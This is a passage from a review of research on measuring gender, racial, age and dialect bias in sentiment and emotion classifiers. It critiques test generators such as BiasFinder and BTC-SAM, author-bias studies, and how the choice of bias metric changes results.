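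Asyrofi and colleagues tested five transformer models, each trained once on film reviews and once on tweets. They compared BiasFinder with MT-NLP, an earlier automatic generator, and with the Equity Evaluation Corpus without its neutral sentences. The table shows the total number of flagged pairs across all five models.

| Test generator | Review models: texts | Review models: flagged pairs | Pairs per text | Tweet models: texts | Tweet models: flagged pairs | Pairs per text |
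|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasFinder | 153,866 | 42,349 | 0.28 | 63,104 | 124,417 | 1.97 |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 8,400 | 22,942 | 2.73 | 8,400 | 2,110 | 0.25 |
| MT-NLP | 285,976 | 4,530 | 0.02 | 59,462 | 4,028 | 0.07 |

BiasFinder flagged the most pairs on both the review models and the tweet models, and Asyrofi and colleagues conclude that it is better at exposing gender bias. But it also generated far more text than the older template corpus contains. Per text, the corpus flagged about ten times as many pairs as BiasFinder on the review models, while BiasFinder flagged about eight times as many as the corpus on the tweet models. Models trained on long reviews may be unstable on very short sentences, which would raise the corpus's rate on the review models for reasons unrelated to gender.

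The number of flagged pairs is also higher than the number of separate problems. A template with 30 male and 30 female versions contains 900 pairs. If the system misclassifies one male version and classifies the other 59 versions correctly, BiasFinder flags 30 pairs for that one error.

In one flagged pair that Asyrofi and colleagues give as an example, the model gave different classes to the "Benedetto" and "Elaisha" versions of a film review. The review calls the film "a piece of crap" and complains that it makes no sense, but ends with "My score: 10". A text this contradictory is probably close to the boundary between positive and negative, where almost any edit could change the result.

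### How far gender moves the score of a film review

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, measured how far the sentiment score shifted rather than how often the predicted class changed. They made two versions of each film review in a standard test set of 25,000, one with all the gendered words on a list in their male form and the other with them in their female form. Using sentiment scores from 0 to 1, they calculated two averages. The total bias is the average of the male score minus the female score, and the absolute bias is the average size of the difference, regardless of which score is higher.

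In one study, researchers trained 63 classifiers by combining seven pre-trained models, three word lists and three ways of preparing the training reviews. They reported significant bias in 57 of them, with 41 favouring the male versions of the text and 16 the female ones. In the 2018 template test, more valence systems favoured women than men, so neither direction holds across tests. The count of 41 to 16 is also less informative than it looks, because the 63 classifiers are built on only seven pre-trained models.

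The shifts were tiny. Absolute bias ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0172, and only six classifiers exceeded 0.01. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that with 25,000 reviews, even a minute difference can be statistically significant. One classifier based on ALBERT, a compact transformer, had an absolute bias of 0.0093 but a total bias of only 0.0002, which was still highly significant. This classifier's scores did change with gender, but the changes favored men in some reviews and women in others, and nearly canceled out.

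Longer word lists usually produced larger shifts. For the standard BERT model trained on unaltered reviews, the absolute bias was 0.0025 with five pairs of pronouns, 0.0037 with 17 word pairs and 0.0056 with 341. Jentzsch and Turan take this as evidence that all these kinds of words carry gender bias. But a longer list also changes more of each review, and a model may respond more to a bigger edit. Giving every person the same gender can also alter the story. A review about a husband and wife would become one about two husbands in the male version and two wives in the female version.

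### Tests written by language models

Editing existing reviews limits the tester to the groups that reviewers write about. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B to write the test sentences. The tester supplies only a type of bias and the groups to compare, such as "religion" and "Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Sikh". The language model lists stereotypes about each group, writes sentences based on them, and rewrites each sentence for the other groups. It also responds to further prompts for synonyms, opposite sentiments, different grammar and new topics.

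Rewording the test sentences changed some results. A sentence about a man or woman who was absorbed in coding and solved hard problems easily revealed no difference, but a reworded version that began "Immersed in coding, he/she effortlessly created intricate algorithms" revealed one. On average, rewording with synonyms or opposites uncovered about 51 cases per model that the original sentences had missed, and changing the grammar uncovered about eight.

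Kardkovács and colleagues ran the sentences through 14 ready-made sentiment models. A case consists of all the versions of one sentence, and it fails if any two versions differ in score by more than 0.2. The detection rate is the share of failures over all models and cases:

detection rate = (1 / (|M| × |T|)) Σ Σ F(t, m)

M is the set of models and T is the set of test cases. F(t, m) is 1 if case t fails on model m and 0 if it passes. The table compares the ChatGPT version of BTC-SAM with the Equity Evaluation Corpus and with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs about stereotypes that paid online workers wrote.

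| Type of bias | Equity Evaluation Corpus | CrowS-Pairs | BTC-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.047 | 0.134 | 0.058 |
| Race | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.112 |
| Age | – | 0.131 | 0.110 |
| Religion | – | 0.122 | 0.170 |
| Sexual orientation | – | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| Nationality | – | 0.112 | 0.144 |
| Disability | – | 0.314 | 0.205 |

On these figures, BTC-SAM detects slightly more gender bias than the templates and considerably more racial bias, but the paper's results for individual models do not fully support that comparison. Averaged over the 14 models, they match the table's BTC-SAM rates for age, disability, religion and nationality, but give a gender rate of 0.112 instead of 0.058. The corpus's rates are also higher, at 0.092 for gender and 0.122 for race. By these averages, BTC-SAM still detects slightly more gender bias than the corpus, but less racial bias (0.112 compared with 0.122).

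The race comparison is also weakened by a difference in the number of pairs per case. A case from the corpus has two sentences and so one pair, while a BTC-SAM case compares up to five racial groups, which makes up to ten pairs. One large difference makes the whole case fail, so a case with more pairs has more chances to fail. For the same reason, the table does not establish that the models are more biased about religion, which has four groups, than about gender, which has two.

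### When the swap goes wrong

All these methods assume that the edited text still makes sense and differs only in the identity. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, shows that a single-word swap can easily break this assumption. Replacing only "Christ" with "Vishnu" in "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church" puts a statue of Vishnu in a church. Changing only one of the two pronouns in "He and his friends" makes the sentence seem to be about two people. Lohia therefore changes several words together, so that "She is going to church" also yields "He is going to temple".

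Changing more words creates other problems. Lohia also proposes replacing words that strongly influence the prediction with their opposites, which turns "He is a polite white man" into "She is a rude black woman". A sentiment system should score these sentences differently because "polite" has become "rude", but the method treats a changed label as evidence of unfairness.

BiasFinder performed worst on occupations. For example, it changed an actor's role from "driver of the tour car" to "secretary of the tour car". Two native English speakers rated samples of its texts for fluency from 1 to 3, giving gender swaps an average of 2.61 and occupation swaps 1.77. The occupation average is below the scale's midpoint of 2, but Asyrofi and colleagues call it passable because they put the midpoint at 1.5. Occupation swaps also produced by far the most flagged pairs on film reviews, 723,416.

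Language models make subtler mistakes. Kardkovács and colleagues discarded 17.61% of their cases automatically, mostly because the versions were identical or did not form a valid comparison. Two of the researchers then removed another 635 by hand, which brought the unusable share to more than a quarter. The faulty cases included these:

- A Christian "Sunday school" became a Muslim "Friday school", an institution that the researchers had never heard of.
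- A request for sentences about "straight" people produced one about a boy who "went straight to the court after school".
- A young athlete trained for a basketball tournament if Christian, the Maccabiah Games if Jewish and a Kabaddi tournament if Muslim.

Some of the examples that Kardkovács and colleagues present as successful detections are doubtful. In one, a blind student makes "tactile paintings" and an autistic student makes "vibrant paintings". "Vibrant" is a positive word and "tactile" is not, so a system could score the sentences differently without responding to either disability. Another example compares an "elderly man" with a "teenager man", which is not normal English.

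### What a higher detection rate proves

Kardkovács and colleagues treat the detection rate as a measure of a test set's quality. Lohia similarly argues that a method identifies more unfairness if it has a higher flip rate, which is the share of original texts for which at least one edited version gets a different label. Lohia's method keeps all the single-word edits and adds others, so its flip rate cannot be lower than the single-word method's, even if every added edit is nonsense.

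A high rate means that a test set contains many inputs on which the models' outputs change. Developers can inspect these examples and run the same set on several models to see which models' outputs change most. However, a high rate does not prove that the identity caused the changes or that the changes are unfair. CrowS-Pairs has the highest rates in the table for five of the seven types of bias, but some of its pairs are invalid. For example, one sentence mocks Asian people for the shape of their eyes, and its counterpart makes the same claim about White people.

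Even a flawless identity swap has to be compared with other edits to the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the results gave little evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

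Those questions were medical, but sentiment tests have the same problem. A gender detection rate of 0.058 is hard to interpret without knowing how often harmless rewording of the same size moves the score by more than 0.2. BiasFinder already generates the texts for a similar check. Each of its templates with a name slot has 30 male versions, so a tester could count how often swapping one man's name for another's changes the class. If these swaps changed the class as often as swapping a man's name for a woman's, the flagged pairs would be evidence of instability rather than gender bias.

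Some bias remains even with this kind of control. Yang and colleagues applied theirs to a system that predicts occupations from short biographies, and found that swapping gender consistently shifted the predictions toward the stereotype. The shifts were small, but rewording did not account for them.

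## Are systems less accurate on texts written by some groups?

Many texts contain no identity term to swap, so researchers who study author bias collect real texts and leave them unchanged. They identify each writer's group, obtain gold labels and compare the system's error rates across groups. If the rates differ between groups for texts with the same gold label, the system violates equalised odds.

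The clearest result is that several kinds of system classify women's texts slightly more accurately than men's. The evidence on African American English is harder to interpret. Language models often label a tweet in the dialect differently from its standard English translation, but it is rarely clear which label is wrong.

Measuring accuracy by group has two weaknesses. Texts seldom come with reliable information about the writer, so researchers often infer the group from a name, a location or the wording itself. Gold labels usually come from annotators, and if an annotator misreads a dialect and mislabels the text, a correct prediction counts as an error.

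### Why a gap in average scores is not enough

Some researchers have no gold labels and compare only the average scores of two groups. But the groups may have different opinions. Suppose that 70 of 100 hotel reviews by women are truly positive, compared with 50 of 100 by men, because the women happened to get better rooms. A system gives every positive review 0.8 and every negative review 0.3, whoever wrote it. The averages are:

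- Women: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65
- Men: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

The gap of 0.10 comes entirely from the rooms, and the system has no author bias.

Equal average scores can also mislead. If men's reviews would average 0.55 and women's 0.65 under an unbiased system, a system that added 0.10 to every man's review would give both groups an average of 0.65 despite its bias. To detect author bias, researchers need to compare texts with the same gold label or give both groups the same mix of labels.

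### Reviews by men and women

Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, used TripAdvisor reviews of hotels and restaurants in England by UK residents, with the same mix of labels for both genders. The gold label was the reviewer's own rating on a five-point scale, so no annotator had to interpret the text. Each dataset contained equal numbers of reviews at each rating and at most one review per person.

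Thelwall trained support vector machines on 1,000 to 8,000 reviews by men, by women or by both, then tested them on other reviews by each gender. With 4,000 training reviews of three-star hotels by both genders, the correlation between predictions and ratings was about 0.78 for women's reviews and 0.76 for men's. Squaring these figures shows that the predictions account for about 61% of the variation in women's ratings and 58% in men's. The gap is small, but the correlation was higher for women's reviews of three-star hotels, four-star hotels, all hotels together and restaurants, with almost every training set.

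Systems trained only on men's reviews still did better on women's reviews of three-star hotels, so a shortage of men's reviews in the training data does not explain the gap. *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018), Thelwall's companion study of a word-list tool, also found men's sentiment harder to detect, and attributes this to men expressing it less explicitly. For example, if a man gives a hotel the top rating but writes "Room as described, breakfast until ten", the text contains little evidence that he liked it.

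Human readers might also misjudge such a review. Without their guesses at the same ratings, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from a weakness of the system and how much from information missing from the text. Equalised odds compares error rates whatever their cause, so it cannot separate the two.

Thelwall inferred gender from first names or the first part of usernames, and kept only names that were at least 90% male or 90% female in the 1990 US census. This excluded about 70% of the data. It removed people with pseudonyms such as "flyboy33" and many Sikhs, whose first names are often gender-neutral, so the results may not apply to them. Some of the remaining reviewers will also be in the wrong group. If those mistakes are unrelated to how people write, they shrink a difference in average error rates:

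measured gap = (1 − e₁ − e₂) × true gap

Here e₁ is the share of the first inferred group that belongs to the second, and e₂ is the share of the second that belongs to the first. If both are 10%, a true gap of 5 percentage points appears as 4. Such random mistakes therefore cannot have created Thelwall's gap, and may have made it look smaller.

Thelwall imagines a company that finds 50% of women's reviews of a product positive and 40% of men's. The company might conclude that the product appeals more to women, when in fact the system is better at detecting women's opinions. A difference of 0.02 in correlation is unlikely to produce a 10-point gap by itself. The difference in correlation also doesn't show whether the system scores men's reviews as too positive, too negative or too neutral.

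Smirnov and colleagues, who used writers' own mood tags as gold labels, likewise found that automatic classifiers underdetect emotions expressed by men. The same result therefore holds in both lines of research, on different kinds of text, and neither depends on annotators recognizing emotion equally well in texts by men and women.

### The age study tested words, not writers

Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, collected 4,151 posts and 64,283 comments from a community of older bloggers who write about ageing. They did not measure how accurate sentiment tools are on older people's writing, because they had no gold labels and no younger bloggers for comparison.

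Instead, they took 121 sentences that used "old" to describe people or ageing, replaced the word with "young", and ran both versions through 15 tools. This tests for mention bias, even though the sentences come from an older community. For example, the tools rated a sentence about an "old guy" standing near the tide line less positively than the same sentence about a "young guy". Other swaps produce nonsense, as when "Old age is worth waiting for" becomes "Young age is worth waiting for".

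Díaz and colleagues report that sentences with "young" were 66% more likely to get a positive score. The 66% is the increase in the ratio of positive to neutral labels. Their regression results imply a smaller rise in the share of sentences labelled positive, from about 31% to 44%, or roughly two-fifths. Both figures apply to word-list tools that developers had validated on reviews or news. For tools that learned from labelled text and were validated on similar material, the same regression implies almost no change, from 40% to 39%. When the tools were tested individually, only 4 of the 15 were significantly more likely to give "young" sentences a positive label.

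A second test used adjectives that word embeddings associate with age. For "stubborn", for instance, the embeddings produced "obstinate" as the older version and "courageous" as the younger one. Across 135,000 generated sentences, the ratio of positive to neutral labels was 9% higher with younger adjectives than with control words, and 9% lower with older ones. This is evidence of age stereotypes in the embeddings but not of bias in the sentiment tools, because "courageous" is a more positive word than "obstinate".

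The blogs do suggest how author bias by age could arise. Members of the community use "Go gray!" to encourage each other to let their hair change colour. A tool that has learned a negative value for "gray" from other people's writing would score the phrase too negatively. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need gold-labelled posts by both older and younger people.

### African American English in tweets, reviews and interviews

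*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compared scores on real texts with different amounts of African American English. The study tested three toxicity models and three sentiment tools: VADER and TextBlob, which use word lists, and Flair, a trained classifier. The texts were 500 tweets, subtitles from 634 YouTube film reviews, 142 interviews with African American speakers, and 39 interviews with white speakers from Ohio.

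In one example, Flair scored a line about friends on a porch 0.98 in standard spelling and −0.73 in a version with dialect spellings and a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. VADER and TextBlob scored both versions 0. These equal scores do not show that the tools are fair, because a word list returns 0 for any sentence that contains none of its words.

The overall results were less consistent. Resende and colleagues counted how many expressions from a dictionary of African American speech each text contained, then controlled for grammar and other features of the vocabulary. Tweets and film reviews with more of these expressions received slightly more negative scores from VADER, and interviews with more of them received more negative scores from Flair. TextBlob's scores were not significantly associated with the number of expressions in any of the datasets.

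The dictionary count is a poor measure of dialect, because white interviewees used more of the dictionary's expressions per interview (480 on average) than African American interviewees did (434). Many entries must be ordinary English words with an additional meaning in the dialect, and the count cannot distinguish the two meanings.

The texts also had no gold labels, so a lower score might be correct. Resende and colleagues therefore searched for pairs of sentences that had similar meanings but scores at opposite extremes. They found 243 such pairs in the interviews. The sentence with the worse score contained more of the expressions in 77% of these pairs and fewer in 12%. In the film reviews, they found 568 pairs, and the sentence with the worse score contained more of the expressions in 48% and fewer in 37%.

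These percentages combine sentiment tools with toxicity models, so they do not measure bias in sentiment analysis alone. The similarity threshold was also low, at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, so two sentences about the same film could easily reach it even if one praised the film and the other attacked it.

### Do language models label both versions of a tweet alike?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a more direct test on 17,479 tweets in African American English. A language model translated each tweet into standard English. Six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, then labelled the sentiment of both versions as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the two versions received different labels in 15% to 53% of cases.

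Some of those differences could be the translator's fault. The study therefore introduces a stricter measure, which keeps only tweets whose label survived the round trip and whose back-translation native speakers judged natural:

cDGI = P(label of original = label of translation | label of original = label of back-translation)

For Gemma-3, one of the most consistent models, 15.1% of labels differed without this restriction and 13.4% with it, give or take 3.2 points. Poor translation therefore seems to explain little of Gemma's inconsistency. The check would still miss a change in tone if the standard English version lost some emphasis and the back-translation restored it, because the first and third versions would then agree.

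Three native speakers also judged whether the sentiment had stayed the same in 2,000 of the examples, and all three gave the same answer 90.9% of the time. But they were assessing the translations, and the study has no gold labels for the tweets themselves, so its consistency scores do not show whether the models misread the dialect, the standard English or both. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would label the two versions differently 67% of the time, so the 53% at the upper end of the range looks more like generally unreliable labelling than a specific reaction to dialect.

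The tweets do have an advantage over Törnberg's messages, to which dialect features had been added systematically. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites work that found that synthetic dialect understates the effect rather than exaggerating it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that most evaluations have used synthetic, stylised or decontextualised text. It uses recorded conversations instead, but tests whether models recognise and produce the dialect's grammar, not how they judge sentiment.

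Evidence with gold labels comes from a related task, stance detection, which classifies whether a text supports or opposes a named target rather than whether its tone is positive. "I'm furious at how they treat Biden" is negative in sentiment but favourable to Biden. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and four small open models on tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. They compared 339 tweets in African American English with 339 in standard English, with the same share of favourable tweets in each group.

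The measure was the difference between the groups in how often a model recognised a given stance. The average difference ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral. Each comparison included only about 55 of the 339 dialect tweets, because they were divided by politician and stance, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of around 0.05. The paper's abstract lists an association between the dialect and opposition to Trump among its significant stereotypes, but the results section describes very little dialect bias and attributes this association to a single model, FLAN-T5.

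Text complexity had a larger effect in most of the models. Dubreuil and colleagues graded posts from a debating website with a readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. Several models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simple posts, with a difference of up to 0.4 for Mistral. This could disadvantage people with less education, but the result is ambiguous in the same way as Thelwall's result on men, because the simple posts may also have stated their position less clearly.

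### How researchers decide which texts are in the dialect

All three dialect studies rely at least partly on the TwitterAAE project to identify African American English. Resende and colleagues explain that its developers estimated a user's race from the account's location and census data, then combined this estimate with words typical of the dialect. The resulting model can classify new texts by their wording alone. It identifies a way of writing that some African Americans don't use and some other people do.

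When a model assigns writers to groups by their wording, its errors are not random. It will tend to pick out tweets with many dialect features and miss those by African Americans who write closer to standard English. A sentiment system that is inaccurate only on the tweets with the most dialect features could then appear much less accurate for African American writers in general. A model that classifies any informal spelling as dialect would cause the opposite error by adding other people's tweets to the dialect group.

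The second error may have affected the stance study. The model classified 339 of 20,914 tweets as African American English. If it mislabeled even 1% of the tweets not written in the dialect as African American English, about 200 of the 339 would not belong in the group. The example that Dubreuil and colleagues give contains "wat", "u" and little punctuation, but no grammar specific to the dialect, such as "he be working" or "ain't nobody". They could therefore have found very little dialect bias partly because the group contained little of the dialect.

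### When the gold labels carry the bias

Comparing error rates solves the problem of different opinions only if the gold labels are equally accurate for every group. Suppose 100 tweets in African American English were written by people who were not angry, but annotators who do not speak the dialect label 20 of them angry, and a system trained on similar annotations makes the same 20 mistakes. The system matches the annotators' labels perfectly but has a false positive rate of 20% when measured against what the writers meant. A system that classified all 100 tweets correctly would appear to make 20 errors, so an evaluator who trusted the labels would choose the worse system.

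Díaz and colleagues cite a finding by Sen and colleagues that gold labels from paid online workers differed significantly from those of people in other communities. They conclude that researchers should treat a sentiment score as an approximation of the opinions of the people represented in the training data. On that view, a score for an older blogger's post estimates how a particular set of Twitter users would have read it.

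The same problem affects emotion classification in African American English. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, a 2025 study of 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles, Dorn and colleagues note that emotion models often rely on annotations that reflect dominant cultural norms. They conclude that biased emotion classification reinforces racial stereotypes. This fits Törnberg's finding that language models labelled messages in the dialect angry more often than the same messages in standard English. Törnberg's comparison needed no gold labels, so annotators' misreadings cannot have hidden or created the gap.

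One solution is to have writers label their own texts, as TripAdvisor does with ratings and TalkLife with mood tags. Writers know what they meant, but their labels can also be unreliable. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, predicting how much empathy people felt from essays they wrote about news stories. The gold labels came from questionnaires the writers filled in, and the researchers judged many of these labels to be wrong, since paid participants may be inattentive or multitasking.

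To correct the training labels, Hasan and colleagues had a language model rate each essay from 1 to 7 and replaced the writer's score whenever the two differed by more than a set amount. This made the system more accurate. In a study of author bias, though, the same correction could hide the bias. If the language model consistently underrated one group's empathy, its ratings would replace the labels that could have exposed the error. Hasan and colleagues kept the writers' own scores in the test set, so they still judged the final system against what people had reported about themselves.

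## Do the tests agree with one another?

Tests meant to measure the same bias often give different results for the same system. The result can change when a tester rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, signals race with a label instead of a name, or puts the same scores into a different formula. Much of this disagreement can be explained, and more detailed reporting would make it easier to spot.

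### Forty rewordings of seven templates

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote 40 new versions of the seven emotional templates in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, with much the same meaning. They swapped in synonyms or changed the tense, punctuation or order of the sentence. For example, "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]" became "My exchange with [person] was [emotion word]". A small group of experts voted on which versions to keep.

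One RoBERTa-based classifier, trained on tweets from the 2018 competition, scored all the sentences. For each template, a paired t-test determined whether the male or the female versions scored significantly higher. Six of the seven original templates favoured men and one showed no significant difference. The table shows the results for the rewordings.

| Verdict on the original | Rewordings | Men higher | Women higher | No significant difference |
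|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men higher (six templates) | 35 | 25 | 1 | 9 |
| No significant difference (one template) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The verdict changed for 13 of the 40 rewordings. A bias towards men disappeared in nine cases, appeared in three and reversed in one. Two templates kept their verdict in all 12 of their rewordings, while the verdict for the "conversation" template changed in three of six.

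These results undermine verdicts based on a single template more than verdicts based on many. Men scored significantly higher in 28 of the 40 rewordings and women in only one, so a tester who pooled them all would probably still conclude that this classifier favours men. A small change in scores can also change a verdict, for example by raising a p-value from 0.04 to 0.06. Some rewordings also change how often a sentence signals gender. Replacing "[Person] found himself/herself in a [emotion word] situation" with "[person] is managing a [emotion word] situation" removes one of its two gender signals, which could shrink the difference between men's and women's scores.

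Wording mattered more in another task that Seshadri and colleagues tested, in which a language model fills in a missing word. They measured the share of positive traits that the model associated more strongly with men than with women. It was 22% when the template used "is", 67% when it used "was" and 6% when it used "can be described as".

Rewording can also affect whether a current model answers. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had two closed models, one of them GPT-6 Luna, rate 500 places on topics such as intelligence. Neither model was less biased under the original wording than under the alternatives, so there was no sign that developers had tuned them to pass that test. But when the places were given as coordinates, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals on intelligence from 10% to 61%. An average over the 39% it still rated may cover a very different set of places from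 an average over the earlier 90%.

### When the template names the race

The 2018 tests used first names to signal race, and most valence systems gave higher scores to sentences with European American names. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) instead used explicit labels such as "White" and "Asian" and found that the White group often did badly.

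They trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to label sentences as negative, neutral or positive. The test sentences came from three sets of templates, each filled with terms for six racial groups. For each group, Kohankhaki and colleagues calculated the share of positive and neutral sentences that the model wrongly called negative, then subtracted the average share across all six groups:

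gap = FPR(group) − average FPR

The false positive rate (FPR) here is how often a model detects negative sentiment in sentences that have none. On the first set of templates, most models had a gap significantly above zero for White-labelled sentences. All the models were also less likely to mistake those sentences for having positive sentiment. The other two sets gave broadly similar results, as did four models that labelled the sentences from instructions alone.

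Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are really biased against White people. Writers tend to mention a person's group when it is a minority but not when it is the majority, as in the German and Japanese templates. Linguists call this pattern markedness. A phrase like "a White cartoonist" is therefore unusual, and a model may make more mistakes on it for that reason alone.

This explanation is plausible but is still a hypothesis. It does not explain why many of the models also called sentences labelled African American negative too often, since writers commonly state that label. Another possibility is that the word "White" often appears in texts about racial conflict, so the models have learned to associate it with negative sentiment. Under either explanation, the result is compatible with the 2018 findings, because a first name can suggest a person's race without mentioning it.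 A company whose customers refer to people by first name far more often than by race would learn more from the test with names.

### Do richer or generated tests solve the problem?

Seshadri and colleagues recommend more varied templates or, where suitable ones exist, test sentences written by people. Variety reduces the influence of any one wording but cannot remove a fault that all the sentences share. Kardkovács and colleagues, for example, found extra failures when they had language models reword their test sentences. One of Kohankhaki and colleagues' three test sets came from Wikipedia descriptions of occupations, which are much closer to ordinary prose than "I saw my uncle in the market", yet every model was less likely to call the White-labelled versions positive.

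Large test sets are also difficult to control. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 prompts that vary race, gender and age. The prompts form 1,890 groups of five, and within each group only race should differ. After removing the race term and correcting "a" and "an", the study found other differences in wording in 1,729 groups (91%). For age, the figure was 98%. If a model treats two of these prompts differently, the other differences in wording could be the cause.

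Templates may also exaggerate the size of a difference. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), paraphrasing the template sentences reduced the measured separation between groups inside language models by about half. That is an intrinsic measure, so differences in sentiment scores may not shrink by the same amount. The contrast between templates and real comments was smaller for Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifier.

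Tests with entirely different designs can disagree even more. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five language models with three methods: multiple-choice questions about social groups, a second language model acting as judge, and a sentiment classifier that scored the models' responses to counterfactual prompts. The third method uses a sentiment system to measure bias instead of testing that system for bias, so any bias in the classifier affects the result.

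For gender, Flan-T5 ranked best according to the judge and worst according to the sentiment classifier. For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on the multiple-choice questions but second according to the judge. Berrayana and colleagues suggest that Llama scored lower on the questions, and higher elsewhere, because it often declined to answer. With only five models, small differences in score can change the ranking, but a model is very unlikely to move from first to last unless the methods reward different behaviour.

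### Three forms of bias measure

Two testers who use the same sentences and the same system can report different numbers if they use different measures. Czarnowska and colleagues surveyed 146 papers, sorted 22 measures, and showed that all of them are versions of three general forms. Each form starts with a base score for every group, such as the average probability of positive sentiment. In the formulas below, b₁ to bₖ are the base scores of k groups, and d is a function that compares them, often the absolute difference.

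- **Group against group:** (1/N) Σ d(bᵢ, bⱼ), where N = k(k − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. In words: compare every pair of groups and take the average. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's difference between women and men is the simplest case, with a single pair.
- **Group against background:** (1/k) Σ d(b₀, bᵢ). In words: compare each group with a reference b₀ and take the average. The reference can be all the texts, a privileged group or the unedited sentence, as in Garg and colleagues' counterfactual gap.
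- **All groups at once:** d(b₁, …, bₖ). In words: calculate one number from all the groups together, such as their range or standard deviation. Prabhakaran and colleagues' score range has this form.

With counterfactual pairs, the tester makes the comparison separately for each original sentence or template and then averages the results.

Suppose a system recognises 90% of the positive sentences about each of two groups and 78% of those about a third. The three pairs of groups differ by 0, 0.12 and 0.12, so the group-against-group measure, which averages these differences, is 0.08. If the background is the overall average of 0.86, the groups differ from it by 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08, which average about 0.053. The range is 0.12. All three figures are correct for the same system, but anyone who compared 0.12 from one study with 0.053 from another would wrongly conclude that the system in the first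 study was more than twice as biased.

### The base score determines what is measured

The choice of base score matters even more. For example, a test might have 20 positive and 20 negative sentences about each of two groups, A and B. The system correctly labels 14 of the 20 positive sentences about group A and 19 of the 20 about group B, and it wrongly labels one negative sentence about each group as positive.

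| Base score | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 6/20 = 0.30 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.25 |
| False positive rate | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0 |
| Rate of positive predictions | 15/40 = 0.375 | 20/40 = 0.50 | 0.125 |

In their experiments, Czarnowska and colleagues found a marked bias on sentences mentioning cis people (those who are not transgender) when they used a measure based on false negatives, but none when they used one based on false positives. A tester who chose only the false positive rate would have reported no bias.

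The base score also determines which definition of fairness a measure uses. The average probability of positive sentiment over all sentences corresponds to demographic parity. The same average over only the sentences with a positive gold label corresponds to the true-positive half of equalised odds. Czarnowska and colleagues advise choosing the score according to the harm of concern. For example, if the worry is that a system will portray a group unfavourably, mistaking positive sentences about that group for negative ones matters more than the reverse.

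Measures based on final classes miss shifts too small to change a text's class. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on probabilities reliably detected moderate effects, but the share of texts whose class changed rarely did.

Ratios can also mislead by making small differences look large when the rates are low. False negative rates of 0.01 and 0.02 have a ratio of 2, while rates of 0.40 and 0.50 have a ratio of only 1.25, although the second difference is ten times as large. Czarnowska and colleagues found that a ratio exaggerated a small difference between male and female names, and they recommend reporting the original scores alongside any ratio.

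### Adding up the groups

Some widely used measures add up the groups' gaps without dividing by the number of groups. If every group has a gap of 0.05, the sum is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 for four groups and 12 × 0.05 = 0.60 for twelve. A system tested on twelve groups then looks three times as biased as one tested on four, although it treats each group no worse. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.05 in both cases.

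A measure that adds up the gap for each group, without dividing by the number of groups, could easily distort a comparison between types of bias. Czarnowska and colleagues tested three age groups and 13 disability groups, so if every gap were equal, the total would be more than four times as high for disability as for age. They found this fault in two influential measures, which add up differences in false positive and false negative rates.

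A third measure adds up the differences between all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups, so it grows with the number of groups even when the average difference stays the same. Four groups make six pairs and twelve make 66. If the average difference is 0.05, the result is 6 × 0.05/4 = 0.075 for four groups and 66 × 0.05/12 = 0.275 for twelve.

Averaging creates a problem of its own, because it can hide one badly treated group. Suppose a tester compares twelve groups with sentences that mention no group. One has a gap of 0.60 and the other eleven have none. The average gap is 0.05, the same as if all twelve had a gap of 0.05. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, describe the available choices with a single formula, the generalised mean:

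Mₚ = ((1/n) Σ vᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the gaps, and a larger p gives more weight to the largest ones. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 0.05. With p = 2, it gives √(0.36/12) ≈ 0.17. As p grows, the result approaches the largest gap, 0.60. If all twelve gaps were 0.05, every choice of p would give 0.05. No value of p is correct for every purpose, but a tester who wants to protect the worst-treated group should choose a high p or report the largest gap.

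### Why a tiny difference can be significant

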